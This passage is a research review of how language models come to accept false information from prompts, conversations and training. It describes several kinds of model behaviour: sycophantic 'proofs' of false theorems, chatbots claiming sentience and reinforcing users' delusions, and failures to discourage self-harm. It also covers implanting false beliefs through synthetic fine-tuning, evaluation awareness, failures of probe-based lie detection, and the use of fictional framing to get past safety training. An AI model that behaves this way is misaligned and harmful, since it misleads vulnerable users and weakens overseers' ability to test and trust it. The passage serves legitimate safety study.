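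Models can also fall back on stored knowledge because they misread the passage. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) gave models very short texts and told them to reply "None" if the text did not answer the question. Llama 2 and Mixtral reliably followed flat statements such as "Bigos is a cake", although bigos is a Polish stew, and GPT-4 did so with one of two prompts. The models often answered from memory when the statement was hypothetical, such as "Bigos could have been a cake", where the right reply is "None" because the statement doesn't establish what bigos is. They also made more mistakes on hypothetical statements than on flat ones when the texts were about invented things, about which they had no stored knowledge, so part of the problem is the grammar.

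### Plausible errors and recent models

Whether more recent models rely on their memory or on a document depends heavily on how plausible the document is and on the task. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) first obtained each model's own answer to a question, for example that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. It then showed the model a passage that agreed with that answer, one that gave a plausible alternative, such as the pull of Mars's gravity, or an absurd one in which a witch held a dance party there.

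In one task, the models were told to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89% of the time after an agreeing passage, 72% after an absurd one and 34% after a plausible one. In another task, when told to use only the passage, it resisted absurd passages and did about 31 points worse with them than with agreeing ones. The plausible alternatives came from collections of questions with more than one defensible answer, so the fall to 34% is clearer evidence of a failure to follow instructions than of belief in a falsehood.

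Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five recent models on false material that contradicted something every model demonstrably knew. From a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health, they kept the 86 that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model then wrote a document supporting the most believable wrong answer.

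On the multiple-choice versions, the models adopted the document's wrong answer in most cases. Across these questions and two older sets of conflicts, only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. When a model mentioned one, it was much more likely to keep its own answer. The most common failure was to follow the document without indicating any problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

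In more realistic tasks, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Users need more help with plausible falsehoods, because they can spot an absurd claim themselves. Few readers of a history handout would question the claim that Newton originally stated his second law as F = ma in the *Principia*, a subtle falsehood from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026).

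Reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their answers, and many chat products hide the reasoning. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopt answers they can recognize as wrong, though longer reasoning reduced this in one model. They also found, across twelve models, that a model is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it already gave that answer some probability. Errors from a calculator or search engine are therefore especially dangerous when they resemble mistakes the model tends to make itself.

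### Questions that take a falsehood for granted

A prompt can mislead a model even when it includes no document. The question "Why did the council close the footbridge?" presupposes that the council did close it. Someone who knows that it didn't has to reject that premise before answering, and people, like models, don't always do so.

The wording of a falsehood makes a large difference to whether a model accepts it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a test of the small model Minerva-7B on 25 facts, with each matching falsehood worded in five ways. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood, the model answered 18 of the 25 questions wrongly. When the same falsehoods appeared in a framing labelled "false premise", it got 3 wrong. Across all five wordings it made 29 errors, and in 25 of them the researchers could still read the true answer from its internal activity. The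 model had the knowledge, but the presupposition kept it from using it.

A false premise should be easiest to catch in mathematics, because a model can check a theorem without observing the world. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took 504 problems from 2025 competitions and had a language model turn each into a plausible but false statement. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined the statements. For example, one original problem asked for the difference between two areas, and the altered version asked for a proof that the difference is 40, which is false. The researchers counted an error whenever a model missed the flaw and produced a "proof".

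The best of the ten models, GPT-5, did this 29% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, did it 70% of the time. All of them had the largest available budget for reasoning. For problems that called for a full proof, the researchers also checked whether each model could solve the original version:

| Model | Errors on all altered problems | Proof problems: original solved | Proof problems: original not solved |
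|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.0% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% |

Petrov and colleagues conclude that models accept false statements more often when they can't solve the original problem. That is clearly true of GPT-5, but the difference is less than one percentage point for GPT-OSS-120B, which "proved" false theorems about as often whether or not it could prove the true versions. Better prompts and further training on examples of good behaviour reduced the errors substantially but did not eliminate them. Models have become far better at mathematics since these tests, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the GPT-OSS-120B results still give reason to doubt that greater skill alone will solve the problem.

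A request for a proof also differs from a forged document because it contains no evidence, only the user's implication that the statement is true. Petrov and colleagues therefore describe the errors as sycophancy, or going along with the user. Another explanation is that nearly all competition problems involve proving true statements, so a model trained on thousands of them would reasonably treat the next statement as true too. Both explanations fit the error rates.

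### What makes a passage persuasive

Relevant passages have more influence, but models are not equally good at judging relevance. Xie and colleagues gave two models passages that were similar to the question but did not mention the people or things it asked about. Given only one such passage, Llama 2 7B took its answer from the passage 92% of the time. ChatGPT did so 18% of the time and usually responded that it was uncertain. When the prompt also contained relevant passages for and against the stored answer, both models nearly always ignored a single irrelevant one.

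The order of the passages also affected the models' answers, although order is not evidence of which passage is right. Given one passage supporting its original answer and one contradicting it, Llama 2 7B kept that answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last. ChatGPT slightly favored whichever passage came first, and order hardly affected GPT-4.

An official style can make a false claim more or less effective, depending on the model. Luo and colleagues presented the same errors as casual posts, encyclopedia entries and formal documents such as scientific articles. Claude Sonnet 5 did fewer of the requested tasks as the documents became more formal, possibly because the formal versions contained more invented detail for it to object to. The other models mostly did the tasks regardless of style.

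A source's name has a clearer effect. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event, such as a date of birth. The models could not have stored an answer, and both values were equally plausible. The researchers compared the models' answers with and without source names to measure how much each name affected them.

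Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All of them tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles made little difference. These preferences are reasonable rules of thumb, but anyone can falsely attribute a table to an agency. Few of the models declined to answer when the sources conflicted. When the researchers added "can't be answered" as an option, seven of the 13 gave it a probability below 4%, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

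Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the model named the one it had disfavored when answering questions. Most of these reversals involved models whose behaviour had already been unusual.

The claimed source of a medical falsehood can also affect how often it misleads language models. Luo and colleagues describe experiments in which Hongjian Zhou and others found this effect by inserting false claims into questions and presenting them as, for example, official guidelines or somebody's own opinion.

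### Repetition and planted claims

Language models can favor a repeated claim over a conflicting one from a more reputable source. Schuster and colleagues gave models one table from a government agency and two identical tables from social media that contradicted it. Every model switched to the social media version, whether the two tables named different users or the same one. The answer probabilities moved by 34 percentage points on average when the users were different and by 30 points when they were the same. When a single social media table named both users at the top, the probabilities moved by only 6 points and the models stayed with the government version.

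In both the single table and the pair of tables from different users, two users say one thing and an agency says another, so only the amount of text differs. A second table from the same user adds no new source, yet it had nearly as much effect as one from a different user. The models responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of each source and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original preference for the government. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect within a single document. Repeating a plausible passage made models rely on it about as much as adding a reasoned explanation did, or more.

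Repeated reports are also common in ordinary news. Metales and colleagues, whose experiments with reprinted stories showed the same weakness, used a program to search 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. It linked 19% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet, which is a low estimate because many of the copied articles were outside the sample. Of 150 labelled pairs, about four in five had a real common origin, such as a news agency, a shared owner or a press release. The rest matched because of standard text such as login pages. A search engine can therefore easily return several copies of one report without anyone trying to deceive the model.

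In June 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated Russian disinformation in about a third of their answers to questions on the subject. The false stories came from a network that included websites posing as American local newspapers, and some of the chatbots cited those websites as sources. Schuster and colleagues cite NewsGuard's work as a real case of models' vulnerability to disinformation, but it doesn't show that repetition was the cause. A chatbot that searches for an invented local scandal may find only the network's own articles.

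In a comparable attack, Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into 15,084 real articles. The open model phi4 accepted 57 to 67% of the claims when given all the reports, depending on how the attacker had varied the text. It accepted far fewer when a program removed the copies first.

### True reports that do not fit

A model that resists false passages may also reject true ones. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to a footbridge being open, and then reads a report that is 20 times as likely if the bridge is closed. The probability of a closure rises to only 17%, so the model should still answer that the bridge is open, though it will be wrong in about one such case in six. If a second, independent report of the same strength arrives, the probability rises to 80% and the model should change its answer. A model that dismisses each report separately because it doesn't fit will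 keep answering that the bridge is open.

Metales and colleagues tested this with facts that the models already knew. Some of the new claims were true updates in the experiment's invented world, and others were lies. The table shows how often three models accepted them:

| Model | True updates, no report | True updates, three identical reports | True updates, three differently worded reports | Lies, three differently worded reports |
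|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | 5% | 20% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 39% | 53% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 11% | 41% | 31% |

Even after three differently worded reports, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected most of the true updates. They also accepted lies nearly as often as true updates. That isn't surprising, because nothing in the text distinguished the two. Both contradicted what the models had learned and came with reports from unknown outlets. Making the models more or less trusting would have changed both acceptance rates together.

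Metales and colleagues had language models decide which claims from a stream of news a smaller model should learn. Because the models rejected many true updates, the smaller model ended up with only 15 to 38% of them. The one-source note that had made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject every lie about invented people also made it reject every true claim about them. Without the note, the model had usually accepted a claim from a single report, so it was treating the note as a reason for suspicion instead of counting the reports as one.

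BonJour's argument that observations would expose a coherent but mistaken system works only if the system can accept observations that contradict it. A model that rejects reports because they conflict with its training keeps its errors as well as its knowledge, and the conflict alone is not enough to determine whether the report or the training is wrong.

### When the user wants the passage followed

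Whether it is a mistake to follow a false passage depends on what the user asked for. Monea and colleagues counted the false answer as a success because they wanted to know whether models could use new information. They call this "grounding", although the answer only has to match the text, not the facts. Xie and colleagues saw the same behaviour as evidence that disinformation can easily deceive a model. In one of their examples, they ask the model to answer "according to the given information and your knowledge", without specifying what to do when the two disagree.

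Sun and colleagues found that a conflict between a passage and what the model knew did little harm when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. It did more harm when the model had to paraphrase, draw conclusions or combine the passage with its own knowledge. One simple remedy, adding an explanation to the passage, made models rely on the passage more. This improved their answers when the passage was the right source and made them worse when it was a distraction.

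A model can also make mistakes by insisting on the truth. Sun and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade answers against a reference. One passage said that people could treat most toothaches at home, and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment was possible, and the reference answer was yes. A model's answer agreed with the reference but repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. This was a grading error because the task was to compare the answer with the reference, although the same objection would have been welcome in a conversation with someone who had a toothache.

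A reply can do what the user asked and also say that the document seems to be wrong. Luo and colleagues check whether models do both, and whether the reader can tell which claims come from the document and which from the model. GPT-5.4 came closest, usually doing the task and correcting the error more often than the other models did. Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused tasks where a mistake could do serious harm, but when it went ahead, it was less likely than GPT-5.4 to flag the problem. With all five models, it became harder to tell where claims came from as the documents became more formal. Someone who gives a model a false report in official style may therefore get back a text in which the report's claims look like the model's own.

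## Fiction, role-play and long conversations

In Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, although no such detective ever lived there. A language model has to keep track of both facts. Some of its training text is fiction, and it can predict the next line of a Holmes story only if it treats Holmes as real throughout the story. It still needs most of its ordinary knowledge, because Holmes's London is also the capital of England. But if a student asks for a list of real Victorian detectives, the model has to leave Holmes out.

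A question doesn't always show whether the user is asking about a story or the real world. Suppose a user and a model have spent an hour on a novel in which the council closes a footbridge, and the user then asks, "Can I cross the river there tomorrow?" The answer is no if the user is planning the next chapter, but yes if they are planning a walk and the real bridge is open. The words are the same in both cases, so the model has to work out from the rest of the conversation whether the user is still asking about the novel.

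### How a model follows a story

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rate short stories after every sentence. For example, they asked how happy the story was on a scale from 0 to 10, then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole. The sadness rating rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and both ratings reverse when he rescues them.

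Linear probes could predict these ratings from the model's internal activity while it was only reading the story, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Activation steering towards one emotion changed the ratings for that emotion and related ones. For example, steering towards sadness also raised the model's ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness.

The ratings that Bigelow and colleagues call beliefs are about the mood or genre of a text. A reader can find a story sad without believing that anyone fell into a hole. The experiment shows that a model keeps a running estimate of what a text is like and revises it in either direction, as the Bayesian account of context predicts. Testing whether the model also separates the events of a text from facts about the world would require questions with true and false answers.

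### Finding a direction for factuality

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran such a test on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models. They started with yes-or-no questions that have settled answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. "Yes" was the correct answer to half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its internal activity as it read the answer. This let them see how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given itself.

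They then trained a linear probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe finds a direction in the model's activity along which the two kinds of answer lie furthest apart, and gives each answer a score, φ, for its position along that direction. For a set of questions, the margin is

margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, incorrect answer)]

The margin is positive when the correct answers score higher overall. If it becomes negative, the probe is classifying the false answers as the factual ones.

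A probe of this kind could be detecting which answer the model is expected to give rather than which answer is true. Post-training rewards correct answers, so in ordinary use the two are the same. To separate them, the researchers put a short exchange about "opposite day" before the questions. The user asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model's replies include the claim that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After this exchange, the margin turned negative for science questions that it had not mentioned. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

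The first probe had therefore learned, at least in part, to detect which answer was expected. Lampinen and colleagues trained a second probe on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that it had to distinguish true from false in both settings. They used this more robust probe for their main results.

### Two conversations that reversed it

The researchers next placed two whole conversations in Gemma's context, as though Gemma had taken part in them. One, taken from earlier research, was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras, supposed centres of energy in the body, and ended up calling itself a god.

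The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. For questions on the subject of the conversation, it became negative. Gemma's own answers changed too, as the share it got right shows:

| Questions about | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
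| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The stable results for general facts show that the probe had not simply stopped working in long contexts. The chakras conversation is the stronger of the two cases because, in the other, "no" counted as the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), and some philosophers would dispute that any answer to that question is settled.

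Who wrote the conversation made little difference. When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, replying to nearly the same user messages, the margin reversed in much the same way. A script that another model wrote had a similar effect. In one such script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and Gemma's representation switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking.

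The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker effect, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little. Larger models generally adapt more to context, but the smallest may also have been worse at following a long conversation. Evidence from other model families is limited. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, as Gemma had, but it got only 52% of the consciousness questions right without any conversation, so the longer test had no reliable starting point.

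These reversals are a problem for using probes as lie detectors. After the chakras conversation, even the more robust probe would have classified the false answers as factual. Probes based on consistency rather than labelled answers were even less reliable, and after long conversations they often failed on general facts too. Steering was also unreliable, because an intervention that made Gemma say "yes" more often without a prior conversation made it say "no" more often after the chakras conversation, though it kept its usual effect after the consciousness conversation.

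### Why open fiction does less

Lampinen and colleagues also tried two conversations in which a user asks for a science-fiction story and the model writes one. A story about a civilization living inside the sun hardly changed the margin for questions about its subject. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and that shares the tested model's name, had more effect, but still much less than the other conversations.

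In all of these cases the false claims appeared in the model's own replies, so authorship does not explain the difference. The request for a story makes the pretence explicit, so a narrator can describe people in the sun without the model itself claiming anything about the sun. Nothing in the chakras conversation marks the claims as fiction. By the last question, the model appears to have spent many messages asserting these things as itself, and another assertion of the same kind best fits those earlier replies.

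Open fiction therefore seems less likely to mislead a model than a conversation in which the model has already taken part. This is a problem for a system that watches for suspicious content, because a wild story about the sun looks more alarming than a calm discussion in which the model has gradually accepted a false view. However, the comparison rests on only two stories, which differed from the conversations in subject and form as well as framing. Labelling something a game also does not always keep a model's answers true. Opposite day was explicitly a game, and it reversed most of Gemma's answers, though the user had asked for false ones.

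People have also used fictional framing to get models to produce material that their safety training would otherwise lead them to refuse.

### Positions that move with argument and reading

A conversation can change a model's answers without asking it to play a character. For *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on an issue, had them do a longer task, and then asked again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a question of safety for up to ten rounds, each trying to convince the other. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure. In a third, it researched the same kind of subject on the web. The table shows how many of its stated positions each model changed:

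| Model | After debate (moral and safety questions) | After reading (political questions) | After web research (political questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

None of these questions was about a plain fact, so the figures do not show how often models came to accept a falsehood. Someone who changes their mind about a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument may be reasoning well. The debate column is also hard to compare with the others, because two models had disagreed on the safety questions from the start, so the positions may not have been very firm. GPT-5's 1.7% suggests that its political answers stay much the same when someone simply asks again,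 so random variation is unlikely to explain its 13.5% after reading.

Web research probably affected models less than the reading task did because it left less text in their context. The research agents mostly collected short excerpts and wrote summaries, partly because of copyright restrictions, while the reading task supplied whole books or long extracts.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether models acted on their new positions. Each model had to choose among software tools, and each choice implied a view, as booking a vegan restaurant might. After debate, GPT-5 changed 40.6% of its choices. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0%, considerably more than the share of its stated positions that changed. When one model tried to persuade the other, stated positions shifted within the first few rounds, but choices kept changing as the conversation got longer.

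To find out which part of a text changes a model's positions, the researchers blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each political question. Grok 4 had changed 90% of the positions they tested after reading conservative texts, and it still changed 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences missing. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than the specific information in it. But Grok also changed 90% when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences. Either part was enough by itself for Grok, which looks more like redundancy than evidence that framing matters more.

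### Conversations that build up a delusion

In some long conversations, a user and a chatbot come to share a belief that is plainly false, for example that the user has awakened a conscious being inside the software. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", although most reported cases involve delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with the majority of human raters in about 78% of a sample. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Such claims were more common in longer conversations and 3.9 times as likely within three messages of a user expressing romantic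 interest. Most of the conversations were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm, the percentages don't show how common these exchanges are among users in general.

A related analysis asks who keeps a delusion going. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to about 390,000 messages from 19 users. Each message that endorses a delusion raises the log odds that later messages will do so as well, and this influence then fades at a rate estimated from the data. There are four possible routes:

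| Influence | Turns until half of it has faded | Average addition to the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on the user | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect over time. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, and for about a quarter of its messages they multiplied the odds by more than seven.

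This fits what happened to Gemma, whose answers followed the part it appeared to have played, but it is weaker evidence of cause because nobody varied what the chatbots wrote. If a conversation stays on the subject of a conscious machine for twenty messages, the chatbot's delusional messages will come one after another, which may appear in the statistics as the chatbot influencing itself. Some of the conversations seem to have started as role-play or fiction that the user only later came to believe, which would make it hard to say when a warning was due.

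Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested five models on the same conversation, in which a researcher playing a vulnerable user called Lee had talked GPT-5 into treating the world as a computer simulation. The models answered a set of worrying messages from Lee with none of this history, with the first 50 turns, or with all 116. Each model received GPT-5's earlier replies as if they were its own. Human raters scored the answers for risk from 0 to 3.

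With the conversation history, some models became riskier and others safer. The average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it for GPT-4o, and from 0.90 to 2.08 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 even without a history. The score for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed low, and it challenged Lee's beliefs and pointed to outside help more with some history than with none. Both of these safer models often apologized for the earlier replies and then contradicted them. Nicholls and colleagues say the riskier models treated the conversation as "a worldview to inherit", while the safer ones treated it as "evidence to evaluate".

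A model that has played a part therefore won't necessarily continue it. The same forged history that drew GPT-4o into the delusion gave GPT-5.2 many reasons to worry about Lee. The study has only one fictional user, and nearly all the results come from a single answer to each message, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Tests on real conversations are less reassuring about newer models. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 harmed users and had other models write the chatbot's next reply for each. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions, claimed sentience or behaved in similar ways at a rate of 15.6%, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. Newer and larger models were not consistently better, and reasoning made little difference. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate by about four percentage points, even after the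 researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved this way. When the excerpts included suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm at a rate of 30.0%, which rose to 41.1% with an extra 350 messages.

The two experiments seem to contradict each other, since GPT-5.2 became safer with more history and GPT-5.4 became less safe. This may be because the experiments start from different points. A single strange message from Lee could be philosophy or a joke, and 50 turns of history make it clear that he is unwell. The excerpts from real users already contained up to 20 messages, which may be enough to reveal a crisis, so a longer history would mostly add pressure to go along with the user. Other models may change in other ways. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, a 2026 comparison of 15 models over a 30-day script, distinguishes four trajectories, each harmful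 in a different way.

Making a chatbot stick to facts would reduce the problem without removing it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model of a chatbot that tries to please its user but can only report facts. It can still lead the user into a delusion by choosing which facts to report. Suppose a user suspects that a coin lands heads three times in four, and the chatbot has a record of 100 flips, half of them heads. If it mentions only ten of the heads, everything it says is true, but a user who takes them for a random sample will multiply the odds that the coin is biased by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

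### Role-play or belief

Lampinen and colleagues think role-play describes their results better than a change of belief does. One of them, Murray Shanahan, had already argued that chat models are best understood as playing characters. In that case, Gemma represented what was true for the character it was playing in the chakras conversation, much as a model represents where Sherlock Holmes lives. The alternative is that the conversation changed what Gemma itself takes to be true, and that its answers and internal activity changed as a result.

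The scripted argument is good evidence for role-play. Gemma's representation of whether it was conscious reversed with each change of speaker, which is much easier to explain if the representation follows whoever is speaking than if Gemma sincerely changed its mind each time. Some models also explicitly distinguished the two kinds of truth. In an example from *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues quote reasoning in which a large Qwen model wrote that it "shouldn't claim I am actually sentient in a scientific sense" but was alive within the narrative. Gemini 3 Pro had gone along with Lee's delusion, but when the researchers revealed the test, it accurately described how it had made things worse, drawing on knowledge that the conversation had kept it from using.

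But a model playing a role can still meet much of the working definition of belief. After the chakras conversation, Gemma stated the false claims and represented them as true, and the models in the debates also acted on their new positions. The contrast between role and belief is even less clear if post-training created the helpful assistant as a character, because then its true answers also come from a role. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that a model's response depends on whether it takes its role from the conversation or has a stable one from training. That would explain why the same history affected the five models so differently, but their experiment did not examine how the models were trained.

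One way to test whether Gemma was playing a part or had come to believe the claims is to end the role. The researchers added a single exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticizes them. The margin for questions about chakras moved a long way towards the correct answers but did not become positive again. One might expect a full recovery if Gemma had only been playing a part, and less movement if it had come to believe the claims. The test is also imperfect because acting as a critic is another role, and the researchers had written the model's criticism themselves.

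A task outside the conversation would better show whether a model had changed its beliefs or was only playing a part. After the chakras conversation, researchers could ask the model to check a real patient's medication list in a separate file, with no mention of spiritual healing. A model that was only playing a part should use ordinary medicine, while one that had changed its beliefs might recommend something else. The debate experiments come closest to this, but they tested opinions, so no choice of tool was clearly a mistake.

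Researchers could also test whether a model still represents the truth while it plays a role. They could train a probe on true and false answers from many role-played conversations and then try it on new ones. If the probe could still distinguish true answers from false ones after the chakras conversation, the model would be representing the truth as well as the character's version of it. Minerva-7B usually still represented the right answer when a false presupposition misled it. A failure would prove less, since another probe might succeed.

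Starting a new conversation would not show whether the model had been playing a part or had changed its beliefs. Its weights are unchanged, so the original answers would return in either case.

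## False facts taught through consistent documents

A false claim that a model learns during training is stored in its weights, so it carries over to every later conversation, unlike a claim the model accepts during a single conversation. Researchers now implant such claims on purpose with a method called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). They have one language model write thousands of documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, then train another model to predict those documents token by token, much as in pretraining.

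Most of this work serves AI safety research. Some researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw, to test whether auditors can detect it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one for studying models that recognize a test without saying so. Other researchers want a model to believe during a safety test that nobody is testing it, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* notes that researchers have also used SDF to set traps that expose misbehaving models and to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Most of these uses depend on the model treating the claim as true instead of just reciting it.

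### From an invented world to training data

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of SDF. The test starts with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the false claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences. One of the false claims is that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, so that doubling the distance cuts the pull to an eighth, instead of the quarter given by the real inverse-square law. The universe context can specify in advance details such as whether a year would still be the same length.

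Another claim is that financial traders unconsciously follow the Fibonacci sequence. Its description names a discoverer, cites an analysis of 14 million trades and includes a neuroscientist who explains the mechanism with brain scans. Each added detail can only lower the probability that the whole account is true, as in Tversky and Kahneman's problems, but it also adds support for the claim within the account.

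A language model then lists kinds of document in which the claim could appear, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, writes them, and revises them after a round of criticism. The documents for the evaluation-awareness model came from 11 key facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. The generator wrote between one and ten documents for each idea.

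Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long. These 20 million tokens cost roughly $80 to generate and would be equivalent to one token for every 50,000 in a trillion-token pretraining run. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web documents and put a fixed tag at the start of each synthetic one. Without these steps, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions.

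### Twenty-four claims and three kinds of test

The 24 false claims fall into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event |
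| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

In most experiments, Slocum and colleagues implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared SDF with two simpler methods, prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F.

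They want to measure what they call belief depth, which is how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. It has three parts: generality, robustness and internal representation.

To test whether the belief generalized, the researchers gave the model tasks that depend on the claim but don't mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also account for it when describing safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

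To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on a false claim and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They used linear probes to examine the model's internal representations.

### How the models used and defended the claims

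After either prompting or SDF, models used the claims widely in their work, except for the egregious ones. AlphaEdit usually failed. It often implanted only one aspect of a claim, and making many more edits per claim did not help. The SDF documents were all in English, but the models also wrote software in line with the claims and repeated them in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The inverse-cube law even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

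Under pressure, prompted models often dropped the claim, while models trained with SDF kept most claims and sometimes cited details from the universe context to persuade their opponent. The consistent background, though also false, helped these models answer objections.

The egregious claims held up less well. A model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticize a text containing the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

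The results for events after the training data ends are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and their false version was often that the event had not happened. The original model already leaned towards those versions.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning would expose the falsehoods. They implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and used four methods to lengthen its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the methods consistently reduced belief in the claims. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one response about baking cakes, it mentioned that 350°F is the common advice but still gave 450°F as its answer.

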